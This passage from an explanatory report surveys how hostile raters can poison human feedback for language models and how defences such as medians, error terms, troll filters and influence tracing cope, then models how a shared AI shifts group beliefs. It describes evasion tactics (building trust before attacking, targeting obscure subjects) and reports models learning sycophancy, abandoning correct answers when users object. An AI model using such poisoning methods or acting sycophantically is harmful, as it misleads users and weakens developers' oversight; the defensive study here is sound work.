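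A company usually knows who its paid raters are, so it can check their work directly. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies one such check, mixing in questions with known answers. But most comparisons have no known correct answer, an obstacle that *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) also describes. A hostile rater could also pass all the known-answer questions by cheating on only one subject.

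According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, when Anthropic collected its early comparisons, it banned a few people whose work was very poor but did not filter raters by how often they agreed with others. It hoped that a large, varied dataset would be worth as much as a smaller one with more checking. This approach keeps sincere dissent in the data, but it would also keep a careful attacker's ratings.

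### Means, medians and trust

Suppose five honest people rate an answer 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 out of 100, and hostile users add ratings of 0. The developer could combine the ratings using the mean, the median or a mean weighted by trust. Here, the weighted mean gives people on the majority's side a weight of 1 and everyone else 0.1.

| Hostile ratings of 0 | Mean | Median | Trust-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
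| None | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Two | 50 | 65 | 67 |
| Six | 32 | 0 | 5 |

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that lets an attacker move it to any value. It is 50% for the median but practically zero for the mean of a large set of ratings, because a single rating on an unlimited scale could move the mean to any value. A scale from 0 to 100 limits this, so hostile users who give 10% of the ratings can move the mean by at most 10 points.

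The median resists a hostile minority well but fails completely against a majority. With six hostile ratings and five honest ones, the median falls further than the mean. The trust-weighted mean also fails in this case, because it gives high weight to the attackers' ratings.

A system can also base its trust in a rater on a longer record of their feedback. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability and the true preferences together, using each estimate to improve the other. However, an attacker could build up trust by rating honestly for months. If the two hostile users in the example had each earned a weight of 2, the weighted mean would be 39, which is worse than the ordinary mean.

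None of these formulas accounts for why someone gave a rating. If the two zeros came from patients who knew the answer was dangerous, the median and the trust weights would suppress their warning just as effectively. Removing raters who seem unreliable can also change many results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters were not attackers, and the new verdicts were not necessarily better.

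### Training that tolerates bad comparisons

A developer can also keep every comparison and limit how much each one affects the reward model. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a separate error term for each comparison to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(recorded choice) = logistic(reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer + error term)

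The error term lets training treat a strange choice as a mistake instead of changing the rewards to fit it. Without a restriction, training could treat every choice as a mistake, so the method adds a penalty of λ for each unit of error, which keeps most error terms at zero. The method therefore assumes that errors are sparse, meaning they affect only a small part of the data. Unlike a correction for random flips, it does not require knowing how often people make mistakes.

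For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and the reward model currently scores the rejected answer 3 points above the chosen one. The model then gives the recorded choice a probability of only 5%. In ordinary training, this comparison would pull on the rewards with a strength of one minus that probability, or 0.95. The best error term is 2.6, which raises the probability to 40% and reduces the pull to 0.6. The pull never exceeds λ, however badly a comparison fits, so a hostile comparison still affects the rewards, but less than in ordinary training.

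The researchers tested this on three simulated robots. In the hardest test, they reversed the comparisons in which one movement was most clearly better than the other. The table shows how each robot performed, first with ordinary training and then with error terms, as a percentage of its performance when trained on the true reward.

| Share reversed | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
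| 6.25% | 94 / 90 | 88 / 92 | 19 / 29 |
| 12.5% | 84 / 87 | 75 / 82 | 15 / 19 |
| 25% | 9 / 21 | 21 / 26 | 8 / 16 |

Error terms helped in eight of the nine cases, but many of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. Both methods did badly when a quarter of the comparisons were reversed.

Bukharin and colleagues also trained Llama-2 7B on public human comparisons without adding errors. An AI judge compared each trained model with its starting point. Adding error terms to DPO raised its win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. The method treated 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons as errors. An AI judge agreed with these labels less often than with the others, but the disagreement could reflect unusual tastes as well as mistakes. They also tested the language model with randomly flipped comparisons,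 but not with a coordinated attack.

Their theorem limits the squared error in the learned rewards to a constant times the sum of two parts. One shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, and the other is proportional to the share of bad comparisons. The reward model therefore becomes accurate if that share shrinks towards zero, but a steady 5% can leave a lasting error. The theorem assumes that the set of prompts and answers is finite and that the rewards and errors are bounded.

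The theorem is weak evidence that the error terms help, because its guarantee holds just as well without them. It sets the penalty on error to the equivalent of λ = 1 in the example above. An extra unit of error always improves the fit by less than 1, so at that penalty every error term stays at zero and the method is identical to ordinary training.

### What the guarantees assume

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes a stronger attacker, who sees the whole dataset and can rewrite a fixed share of it, including the answers. The method fits a reward model, drops that share of the comparisons, the ones that fit worst, and refits the model. It repeats this until the fit stops improving much. When the data cover the possible behaviours less well, it also chooses the policy cautiously, assuming unfavourable rewards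 among those consistent with the data.

How much protection this gives depends on the data. If the comparisons vary in every direction that affects the reward, the guaranteed limit on the policy's loss is roughly proportional to the corrupted share. If they cover only the behaviour of a good policy, the limit grows with the square root or the fourth root of that share, depending on the exact assumption. Reducing the corrupted share from 1% to 0.01% would make a proportional limit 100 times smaller, but a square-root limit only 10 times smaller and a fourth-root limit about 3 times smaller.

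These guarantees also require the reward to be a weighted sum of known features and the developer to know the corrupted share. Mandal and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in a grid world but did not test a language model. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) reports that the original proof left out a factor, but also finds a loss proportional to the corrupted share when the data vary in every direction.

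*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that receives one comparison per round. An attacker sees each honest choice and can reverse up to C choices in total. A false comparison does the most damage when it involves behaviour unfamiliar to the learner, so the method gives such comparisons less weight. It sets each weight before the learner receives the choice, so reversing that choice cannot affect its weight.

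The guaranteed limit on total loss has two main parts, one that grows with the square root of the number of rounds and one that is proportional to C. Ni and Lai judge a policy by the average of its worst outcomes. If they count only the worst 20%, each false comparison raises the limit by five times as much as it would if all outcomes counted.

In small simulations with 6,000 rounds, the weights roughly halved the total loss compared with a similar method without them when the attacker could reverse 20 choices. A simpler method that ignored the attack sometimes lost less, but with many false choices its estimated range for the reward no longer contained the true value. The guarantee also requires an upper limit for C, which a developer facing unknown attackers would have to guess.

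Both approaches put sincere minorities at a disadvantage. Dropping the comparisons that fit worst removes those made by people who disagree with the majority. Giving less weight to unfamiliar cases could reduce the influence of patients with a rare disease, because few other people rate answers about it. Dropping the worst-fitting comparisons may also fail to remove any hostile ones when hostile users supply all the ratings on a subject, because their comparisons fit each other.

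### Why some error always remains

No formula can remove all the damage from manipulated feedback, because an attack can make two different populations produce identical data. For example, if a company collects 1,000 choices between Answers A and B and knows that 100 are hostile, but not which ones, it may be unable to tell which answer most of the other 900 favour.

| | Honest choices of A | Honest choices of B | Hostile choices | Recorded result |
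|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 500 | 400 | 100 for B | 500 to 500 |
| Second population | 400 | 500 | 100 for A | 500 to 500 |

The true share who prefer A is 55.6% in the first population and 44.4% in the second. Any method that uses only the choices must give the same estimate for both, so it will be wrong by at least 5.6 percentage points for one of them. As with a shared bias, more data doesn't help if 10% of it is still hostile. With 1% hostile, the unavoidable error is about 0.5 points, so the error is almost proportional to the hostile share when that share is small. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) uses the same kind of argument for numerical rewards and finds an unavoidable error that grows with the square root of the corrupted share.

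Shi and colleagues proved that adding more sources doesn't remove this error either if they can all be wrong in the same direction. To tell the two populations apart, the company needs other information, such as who made each choice or whether Answer A is factually correct.

### Telling trolls from helpers

Hostile users often misbehave more than once, so a system can detect them from their other ratings. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this at Meta. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using about 200 examples that simulated users had written and labelled. Half of the users were honest "helpers" and half were trolls.

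Their methods trained a model on part of the data and compared its predictions with the users' labels for the rest. One method removed each label that disagreed with the prediction. Another removed everything from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too many times, and a third combined the two. The table shows the final classifier's error rate on clean test data. In the last column, the trolls submitted only disguised unsafe messages and labelled them all safe.

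| Method | Helpers only | Trolls reverse 80% of labels | Trolls label everything safe | Disguised unsafe messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Combining the two methods worked best against most trolls and added only one percentage point of error when everyone was honest. But against trolls who reversed labels, only 54% of the examples it removed should have been removed. The small average increase in error can therefore understate the harm to particular users whose honest labels the filter discards.

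All three filters made the classifier worse when trolls submitted only disguised unsafe messages. The data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so the model had nothing to compare the false labels with. An attack on an obscure subject creates the same problem.

Meta also tried this approach on 527 messages from people talking to BlenderBot 3. Considering a user's other messages identified poor messages more accurately than judging each one separately. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) also reports that user-based methods worked best. The Meta test covered people's messages to the chatbot, not their ratings of its answers, and the simulated study used a small classifier. Later work has often started with a trained model's behaviour and looked for the data that caused it.

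### Tracing a behaviour to the ratings behind it

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example had slightly more weight, without retraining the model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this to reward models. They chose a small set of trusted comparisons, then estimated whether giving each training comparison more weight would make the reward model better or worse at predicting the trusted choices. The comparisons estimated to do the most harm are the first to inspect.

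In one test, 4% of 15,000 comparisons were altered to favour sycophantic answers, and in another, 7% were altered to favour long ones. Given one altered and one unaltered comparison, the method would rank the altered one as more harmful 71% of the time for sycophancy and 80% for length. Guessing would achieve 50%, and most rival scoring methods achieved about 60%.

They also used the method to look for a preference for long answers in Anthropic's original data. People who checked the 100 most suspicious comparisons considered 47 of the labels wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. But they considered 38 of the suspicious labels correct and 15 of the pairs tied. Deleting all 100 would discard many good judgements, so it is safer to use the method to choose which comparisons a person should review.

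As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, and preparing 100,000 training comparisons took about 11 hours of computing. But it is hard to know what the trusted set should test. Comparisons that favour concise answers help find a length bias but would do little to find false claims about a particular company. Accuracy at finding length bias also fell from 80% to 62% when the trusted comparisons came from a different dataset.

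A probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, can reduce the compute needed to trace behaviour to training data. After DPO training, a version of OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that removing the comparisons flagged by probes and retraining significantly reduced this behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that simple probes could be competitive with other methods at filtering data for safety while running 20 times faster.

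Tracing works less well when many examples each contribute a little. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines about 260,000 AI-written comparisons used to train OLMo 3 7B. Training on them increased how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, from 12% to 32%. Yet the researchers found no examples of this behaviour in the data, and removing up to 60,000 suspicious comparisons had little effect.

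A small but consistent difference between the models that wrote the answers seems to have caused this. In half of the data, a model more prone to giving in had written every preferred answer, and a less prone one every rejected answer. Training on this half alone gave a rate of 35%, while swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%. Ordinary users cannot choose which models write the answers, so this result matters most for datasets that developers buy or download.

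*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a similar problem with training data that models learn by imitation. For most behaviours, using standard tracing methods to choose which documents to remove worked no better than removing documents at random. But the methods worked when researchers had mixed a distinct set of harmful examples into harmless data. An attack that repeats one false claim may therefore be easier to trace than a general tendency such as flattery, if someone notices the claim.

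### Checks before and after release

A general test can easily miss a narrow change. If a model answers 63% of 1,000 questions correctly and only one question concerns the subject an attacker chose, getting that question wrong lowers the score by 0.1 percentage points. Using a different sample of 1,000 questions could easily change the score by 3 points. This is why the attacks by Hilel and colleagues barely changed general scores.

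Targeted tests compare the old and new models on subjects where the feedback looks unusual, for example because a few accounts supplied most of it. If the share of false answers about one medicine rose from 5% to 50%, asking 50 questions about it would make the change obvious. A doctor could check whether the new answers were right, which would distinguish an attack from patients' legitimate complaints about the old answers. But expert checks are expensive, and testers can miss subjects they did not think to test or behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase.

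Developers can use the feedback data to help decide what to test. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes a way to predict, before training, which behaviours DPO will strengthen or weaken, and to trace each prediction to the data behind it. The predictions matched the results of training with an R² of 0.9, but this does not show that the method would catch an attacker trying to evade it.

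In a staged rollout, a company gives an update to a small group of users first. This limits the harm but may not reveal it. If a chatbot has a million conversations a day and 1% of them use the new model, a subject that comes up once in 10,000 conversations would appear in those 10,000 about once a day, and the user might believe a false answer. A longer trial would catch more false answers, but it would also delay useful corrections, such as the right dose of a medicine.

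If the company finds a problem, it can return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but this also undoes every other improvement made since that version. The older the manipulation, the further back the company must go, so it needs to keep several earlier versions and a record of which feedback trained each one. The false ratings also remain in the stored data. Unless the company finds and removes them, the next round of training can teach the model the same falsehood.

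## How does a shared AI change what a network of people believes?

A company that deletes false ratings still can't undo what its chatbot has already led people to believe. Those people talk to friends, post online and rate later answers, so the chatbot's past output can end up in its training data even when everyone is honest. Nobody has tracked this loop across a whole population over a period of years. Researchers instead study it with mathematical models, in which a belief is a number that changes according to fixed rules.

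### Averaging without an AI

Most of these models build on one that Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In each round, every person replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to, possibly including themselves. The weights never change. If a chain of listening connects everyone to everyone else, and beliefs don't keep swapping back and forth, everyone ends up with the same belief. This shared belief is a weighted average of the starting beliefs, with more weight on people whom others listen to, especially if those others are influential themselves.

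Suppose people are estimating how well a cold remedy works, on a scale from 0 to 1. The majority, which is twice the size of the minority, starts at 1, and the minority starts at 0. Everyone's information is equally good, so the best pooled estimate is the average, 0.667. But people are five times as likely to be linked to a given person in their own group as to one in the other group. A member of the majority therefore gives 91% of their attention to their own group and 9% to the minority (a ratio of 5 × 2 to 1). A member of the minority gives 71% to their own group and 29% to the majority (5 to 2).

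After one round, the majority's belief is 0.91 and the minority's is 0.29. After two rounds they are 0.85 and 0.46, and both eventually settle at 0.759. The minority gives the majority 29% of its attention, while the majority gives the minority 9%, so the majority has about three times as much influence although it is only twice as large. The learning gap, which is the distance between the settled belief and the best pooled estimate, is 0.092.

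### Adding an AI that averages everyone

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an aggregator to this network, an AI that averages people's beliefs and shows them the result. Its training weights determine how much each group's beliefs count. They could be unequal because one group writes more online, for example, or because a company's raters don't represent its users. Two rules then apply in every round:

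AI's new output = ρ × its last output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs

person's new belief = (1 − b) × average of the people they listen to + b × AI's last output

A high ρ means the AI refreshes slowly. The number b is how much a person relies on the AI. The paper calls it β, but this report already uses β for optimisation pressure. The AI's first output is the weighted average of the starting beliefs.

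The paper's first theorem gives the belief on which everyone settles:

final belief = (α + zT) × starting beliefs ÷ (1 + sum of z)

z = (1 − ρ) × α × [I − (I − B)T]⁻¹

Here α lists the training weights, T contains the weights people give each other, B contains each group's reliance, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Suppose b is 0.2, ρ is 0.5 and the AI gives the majority 90% of the training weight. Then z is 2.04 for the majority and 0.46 for the minority. The majority's starting belief contributes 0.9 directly and 1.98 through the network. Dividing their sum by 3.5 gives 0.824, so this AI makes the learning gap larger.

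| AI's weight on the majority | Settled belief | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.759 | 0.092 |
| 90% | 0.824 | 0.157 |
| 67% | 0.716 | 0.049 |
| 56% | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| 50% | 0.639 | 0.028 |

When both groups rely on the AI equally, the settled belief in this example is 0.54 times the belief the network would have reached alone (0.759), plus 0.46 times the AI's weight on the majority. The AI therefore helps if that weight is between about 36% and 76%. Representing each group in proportion to its size reduces the gap but doesn't close it, because conversation has already given the majority extra influence. To cancel that extra influence exactly, the AI has to give the majority less weight than its share of the population.

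### Why a fast AI is fragile

A company that knew the whole network could calculate the right weight, but in practice it doesn't know exactly who listens to whom or how much each group relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any training weights would improve on having no AI across a range of networks and every possible pattern of reliance.

The following results, calculated from their formula, show why this is difficult. They use the same network and ρ as before, but only one group relies on the AI, with b at 0.9.

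| AI's weight on the majority | Only the majority relies on it | Only the minority relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.515 | 0.740 |
| 55% | 0.544 | 0.761 |
| 60% | 0.576 | 0.779 |

The result must fall between 0.575 and 0.759 to improve on the network without an AI. No single weight achieves this both when only the majority uses the AI and when only the minority does. If only the majority uses it, the AI mostly exposes the majority to the minority's views, and a weight below 60% overcorrects. If only the minority uses it, the AI mostly exposes the minority to the majority's views, and a weight above 54% increases the majority's excess influence.

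The paper's main theorem is that some range of training weights improves learning in every case considered when ρ is above a threshold, but no range does when ρ is below it, meaning the AI refreshes quickly. The proof puts the threshold at 0.5 or higher, for networks whose possible degree of separation covers a wide range. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, links within a group must be more than 4 times as likely as links between groups at the low end of that range, and more than 40 times as likely at the high end. These conditions simplify the proof, and the result may hold without them.

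The proof's formulas can also be used to calculate thresholds for ρ. If the company knows that in-group links are five times as likely as links between groups but knows nothing about reliance, ρ has to be above about 0.69. When ρ is 0.9, any weight on the majority from 59% to 69% works. If in-group links could be anywhere from 5 to about 40 times as likely, the threshold rises to about 0.98, so the AI can take only about 2% of each new output from current beliefs.

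Slow refreshing helps because the AI's first output averages the beliefs people held before they influenced each other, and a slow AI stays close to that average while people's beliefs shift. A fast AI soon replaces it with an average of beliefs that already reflect the majority's extra influence and the AI's own earlier output. As ρ approaches 1, everyone ends up at the weighted average of the original beliefs, which is the best estimate if the weights match the groups' sizes.

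A slower AI can widen the learning gap if its weights are badly chosen. In the example with equal reliance of 0.2, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the gap from 0.049 to 0.023 if the AI weights the groups by size. But if it gives each group half the weight, the gap grows from 0.028 to 0.102, which is larger than it would be without the AI.

### Giving the minority extra weight

A developer might favour the minority to compensate if conversation gives the majority too much influence. Acemoglu and colleagues find that this helps only when the groups are moderately separate. The table uses the original settings, with b = 0.2 in both groups and ρ = 0.5.

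| In-group links | No AI | 40% weight on the majority | 90% weight on the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0.667 | 0.590 | 0.733 |
| 5 times likelier | 0.759 | 0.592 | 0.824 |
| 20 times likelier | 0.788 | 0.509 | 0.869 |

When the groups mix freely, the network reaches the best estimate on its own, and an AI that favours the minority can only make that estimate worse. At 5 times, the AI overcorrects but still leaves people closer to 0.667 than they would be without it. At 20 times, the groups hear so little from each other that the AI becomes the main connection between them, and its tilt towards the minority largely determines the result.

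If both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority is r times as large as the minority, giving the majority a weight above r²/(r² + 1) always makes learning worse, and the damage grows as the groups become more separate. For a majority twice as large as the minority, that threshold is 80%. Smaller weights can also do harm, as in the first example, where any weight above 76% did.

### One AI for everything, or one for each topic

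Another version of the model has two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one of them. On each topic, the informed group starts with the correct belief of 1, and the other group starts at 0. Acemoglu and colleagues compare a single global aggregator, which uses the same training weights for both topics, with two local aggregators that each learn only from the group informed about its topic.

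For the local aggregators in the table, b is 0.2 in the informed group and 0.1 in the other. The global aggregator weights both groups equally, and both rely on it with b = 0.2.

| | Majority's topic | Minority's topic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.759 | 0.241 |
| One global AI | 0.639 | 0.361 |
| Two local AIs | 0.856 | 0.509 |
| Correct belief | 1 | 1 |

The local aggregators do better on both topics. The paper proves that they always beat having no AI, provided the informed group relies on its own aggregator more than the other group does. It also proves that replacing them with a global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic. The weight a global AI puts on the majority helps on the topic the majority understands and hurts by the same amount on the other, so its results on the two topics always add up to 1, while the local aggregators' results always add up to more than 1.

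The comparison favours local aggregators by design, because they are set up to learn from the right group for each topic, while the global aggregator uses the same weights for every topic. A real chatbot can learn to give more weight to doctors on medicine and to farmers on soil. In this model, a global AI with separate weights for each topic could match the local ones, so the result supports using the right sources for each subject, which doesn't necessarily require separate products.

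The result also depends on the uninformed group's starting belief. People who know nothing about a topic start with a definite belief of 0, which others average in as though it were evidence. If uninformed people could say "I don't know" and leave their belief out of the average, even the network without an AI could reach the right answer.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

In the basic model, each person starts with one piece of information, and its error is independent of everyone else's. Within a large group, these errors would mostly cancel and leave the average close to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with two large groups starting at 1 and 0. The learning gap is proportional to the difference between the groups' starting averages. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the groups have 2,000 and 1,000 members, their averages would typically differ by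 only about 0.02, so a gap of 0.092 would shrink to about 0.002.

The large gaps in the examples therefore occur only if groups are small or their members share an error, perhaps because they read the same misleading article. But if members share errors, the plain average of everyone's beliefs may no longer be the best estimate. The model is more convincing as an account of how an AI redistributes influence than as a prediction of how wrong people would become.

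People in the model also average naively, without accounting for shared sources. If a friend, a colleague and the AI all repeat the same post, it can count three times. Someone who realised that the AI had learned from their own group would trust its agreement less. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* reviews alternatives, including one in which people first update properly on their own evidence and then average the result with their neighbours' beliefs.

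Adding new evidence to the model would change its results most. If people kept receiving unbiased evidence and always gave it some weight, their beliefs would eventually fluctuate around the truth whatever the AI's training weights were, although a badly weighted AI could delay this. The permanent gap exists because evidence stops arriving after the first round. The model therefore fits questions that people rarely get to check, such as a medicine's rare side effects, better than questions they can easily check, such as whether a recipe works.

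The case for slow refreshing is also weaker when the truth can change. With ρ at 0.98, half the weight in the AI's output comes from material at least 34 rounds old. That memory is valuable in the model because the truth stays the same. If the recommended dose of a medicine changed, the same memory would keep the old advice in circulation.

The aggregator is also much simpler than a chatbot because it reports the same average to everyone. Strong optimisation pressure could increase the majority's advantage more than averaging does. A sycophantic chatbot might instead tell each group that it is right, which would keep the groups' beliefs from converging. Acemoglu and colleagues have not tested their predictions on people and suggest experiments as future work.

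### One person who never updates

The proof that everyone reaches a shared belief based on all the starting beliefs assumes that every person listens to others. Acemoglu and colleagues don't work out how a single person who never updates their beliefs would affect the AI, but their equations are enough to derive it.

Let c be this person's fixed belief and w the AI's training weight on them. Everyone else relies on the AI by at least b. Let D be the largest distance from c among the AI's output and the other people's beliefs. In the next round, a share (1 − ρ)w of the AI's output comes directly from the person at c, so its distance from c is at most

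[1 − (1 − ρ)w] × D

One round later, everyone else has averaged in that output, so their distance is at most

[1 − b(1 − ρ)w] × D

The AI's own distance is also within this limit, so the largest distance shrinks toward zero by at least this factor every two rounds. Any positive training weight therefore draws everyone to the belief of the one person who never changes their mind, even if nobody else listens to that person directly. Without an AI, the same thing happens in a connected network if at least one other person listens to them.

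Convergence can take a very long time. Suppose everyone else starts in agreement and doesn't listen to the person directly, with b at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5. If the person's training weight w is 1%, halving the distance between the others' beliefs and the person's takes about 480 rounds. If the person is one of a million users with equal weight, it takes about 5 million rounds, or some 13,000 years at one round a day. A coordinated group whose fixed beliefs make up 10% of the training weight would need only 47 rounds. Raising ρ to 0.9 roughly doubles the time but doesn't change the outcome.

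Even a little independent evidence stops this takeover. If everyone else gives 5% weight in each round to the evidence they started with, a person with a training weight of 1% moves them only about 4% of the way to c. If two people never update and they disagree, the rest of the network settles between their two beliefs.

Fixed behaviour can also help a group. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a few bots that sometimes acted at random helped people coordinate, and another in which participants who always cooperated kept cooperation going among more selfish ones. These studies concern actions rather than beliefs about facts, but they support the idea that a few participants who don't adapt to others can affect many of them.

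### An older model of mutual learning

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) simulated a similar loop between an organisation and its members. The organisation has a "code", a set of official beliefs that members learn from and that also changes in response to them. Reality consists of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. The code starts blank, and each of the 50 members starts with random beliefs about the facts, with some left blank.

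In each round, if the code has a belief about a fact that differs from a member's, the member adopts the code's belief with probability p₁. The code learns only from members who have more correct beliefs than it does. If most of them disagree with it about a fact, it may switch to their view, and a higher learning rate p₂ or a larger majority makes this more likely. For example, if p₂ is 0.5 and three more of these members disagree with the code than agree with it, the chance that it switches is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%.

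March ran each combination of learning rates 80 times. Members and the code always ended up with the same beliefs, and often some of these were false. The organisation's beliefs were most accurate when members learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from them. Fast learners benefit at first, because the code is usually more accurate than the average member. But once they have copied the code, it can learn nothing more from them, and any correct minority beliefs they held are lost.

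Mixing slow and fast learners produced more knowledge than giving everyone the same intermediate learning rate. Before the system settled, slow learners contributed most of the improvement but fast learners gained most from it, so individuals had little incentive to learn slowly. Similarly, people who check a shared AI's answers against their own experience might improve it for everyone while saving less time themselves.

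New members can also bring in different beliefs. In March's simulation, when members learned quickly, moderate turnover improved the code, even though newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends the simulation, also found that a low rate of turnover reduced the harm from fast learning. March warned that the benefit would shrink if an organisation recruited people who already agreed with its code. The same could happen with a shared AI if its new users had already picked up its views from other people.

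Turnover mattered even more when reality changed. When each fact had a 2% chance of reversing each round, the code's accuracy first rose and then fell to the level of guessing, because once everybody agreed, nobody was left to correct it. The code stayed moderately accurate when each member had a 10% chance of being replaced each round.

### Should the AI learn quickly or slowly?

March's result seems to contradict the threshold in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. His code does best when it learns quickly from members who learn slowly, while their AI must update slowly to be reliably useful. The results differ mainly because March's code learns only from members who are more accurate than it is, so faster learning spreads better information. The AI in the other model uses fixed weights and cannot identify who is right.

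The models also differ in how beliefs change outside the AI or code. March's members influence each other only through the code, so slow learners keep their original beliefs for a long time. People in the DeGroot network keep averaging with their neighbours even if they ignore the AI, and an AI that refreshes quickly soon has no independent beliefs to learn from.

March's model and the aggregator model agree more when people learn quickly. March found that if members adopt the code's beliefs quickly, the organisation ends up knowing more when the code learns slowly. In both models, learning works better if the original variety of beliefs survives long enough to be used. Members who learn slowly in March's model preserve that variety by keeping their own beliefs for longer, whereas a slow aggregator preserves an average of the original beliefs.

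The two models differ on the effect of reliance. In March's model, adopting the code's beliefs more slowly generally leaves the organisation better informed. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the effect depends on the training weights. With ρ at 0.5 and each group weighted by its size, raising reliance (b) from 0.05 to 0.5 moves the settled belief from 0.744 to 0.692, which is closer to the best estimate. With 90% of the weight on the majority, more reliance increases the error.

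*Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues, 2021) extended March's approach by adding machine-learning systems to simulated organisations. In the simulations, these systems could reduce the need for people to explore new ideas themselves. Human adjustments to the systems mostly helped, but could become less useful or even harmful under some conditions. Relying on the systems' knowledge could help an organisation keep up with a changing environment, but this required a large investment in setting up the systems and coordinating them with people.

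The first finding qualifies March's emphasis on slow human learners, because machines may supply some of the variety that people lose by learning quickly. The finding about changing environments conflicts with the argument for slow refreshing. A likely explanation is that a machine-learning system can find patterns in new data about the world, while Acemoglu and colleagues' aggregator can only recombine what people already believe. But Sturm (2023), in *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance*, warns that such systems miss anything their data doesn't capture, and that a sudden change can make them obsolete until people retrain them.

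Some evidence comes from *The Case of Human-Machine Trading as Bilateral Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Koppe and colleagues, 2021), which studied traders and a machine-learning system that learned from each other at Allianz Global Investors, an asset manager. Both chose among more than 190 trading algorithms to carry out orders. Sturm's later account compares 988 orders that traders handled before they could see the system's advice with 785 they handled afterwards, along with the system's own trades. Performance improved, and the traders and the system did better together than either had alone.

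The study compared different periods without randomly assigning the advice, so changes in the market could explain part of the improvement. One of the researchers also worked at the company as a trader and helped introduce the system. But the company scored every trade against a market price, so the traders and the system could learn from results as well as from each other. Acemoglu and colleagues' network and ordinary chatbot conversations usually lack such a score.

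## Do people and AI amplify each other's errors in experiments?

People and AI can amplify each other's errors, at least over one round of training and use. In the clearest experiment, people with a slight bias trained an AI that became more biased than they were, and new people who worked with that AI picked up part of its bias. In the same study, an accurate AI made people more accurate.

### From people to an AI and back

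In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The correct answer was "more sad" for exactly half of the sets, but people chose it slightly more than half the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier, a much simpler AI than a chatbot, on these 5,000 answers and tested it on new faces.

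Next, 50 new people did the task alone and then with the AI. In each of 300 trials with the AI, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change theirs. The table includes only the answers they gave before seeing the AI's answer for the same face.

| Who judged the faces | Share judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| AI trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New people, working alone | 49.9% |
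| New people with the AI, average | 56.3% |
| New people with the AI, last 50 trials | 61.4% |

The new people had therefore learned the bias and were not just copying individual answers. In a parallel test, people took the AI's place. A second group studied the first group's answers and then called 54.8% of new sets more sad, which was not significantly different from the first group's share. A third group showed no clear increase in bias after seeing the second group's answers. It called 51.5% of sets more sad, compared with 50.6% when working alone.

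People also trusted the AI more, changing their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI but in only 11% of disagreements with a person. To separate the effects of the answers and of trust, Glickman and Sharot swapped the labels. By the end, people who saw the AI's answers but believed they came from a person judged 55.3% of sets to be more sad. Those who saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI reached 54.6%. Both figures are well below 61.4%, so the AI's larger bias and people's trust in AI both contributed.

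The AI exaggerated the bias because the first group's answers were also noisy, with only 63% of them correct. When the researchers instead trained the AI on correct labels and switched 3% of them to "more sad", its bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it called every set more sad. Random labels have nothing to do with the faces, so the AI does best by always guessing the more common label, which is right 53% of the time. Random errors can therefore lead an AI to greatly exaggerate a small systematic bias.

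### What an accurate AI did

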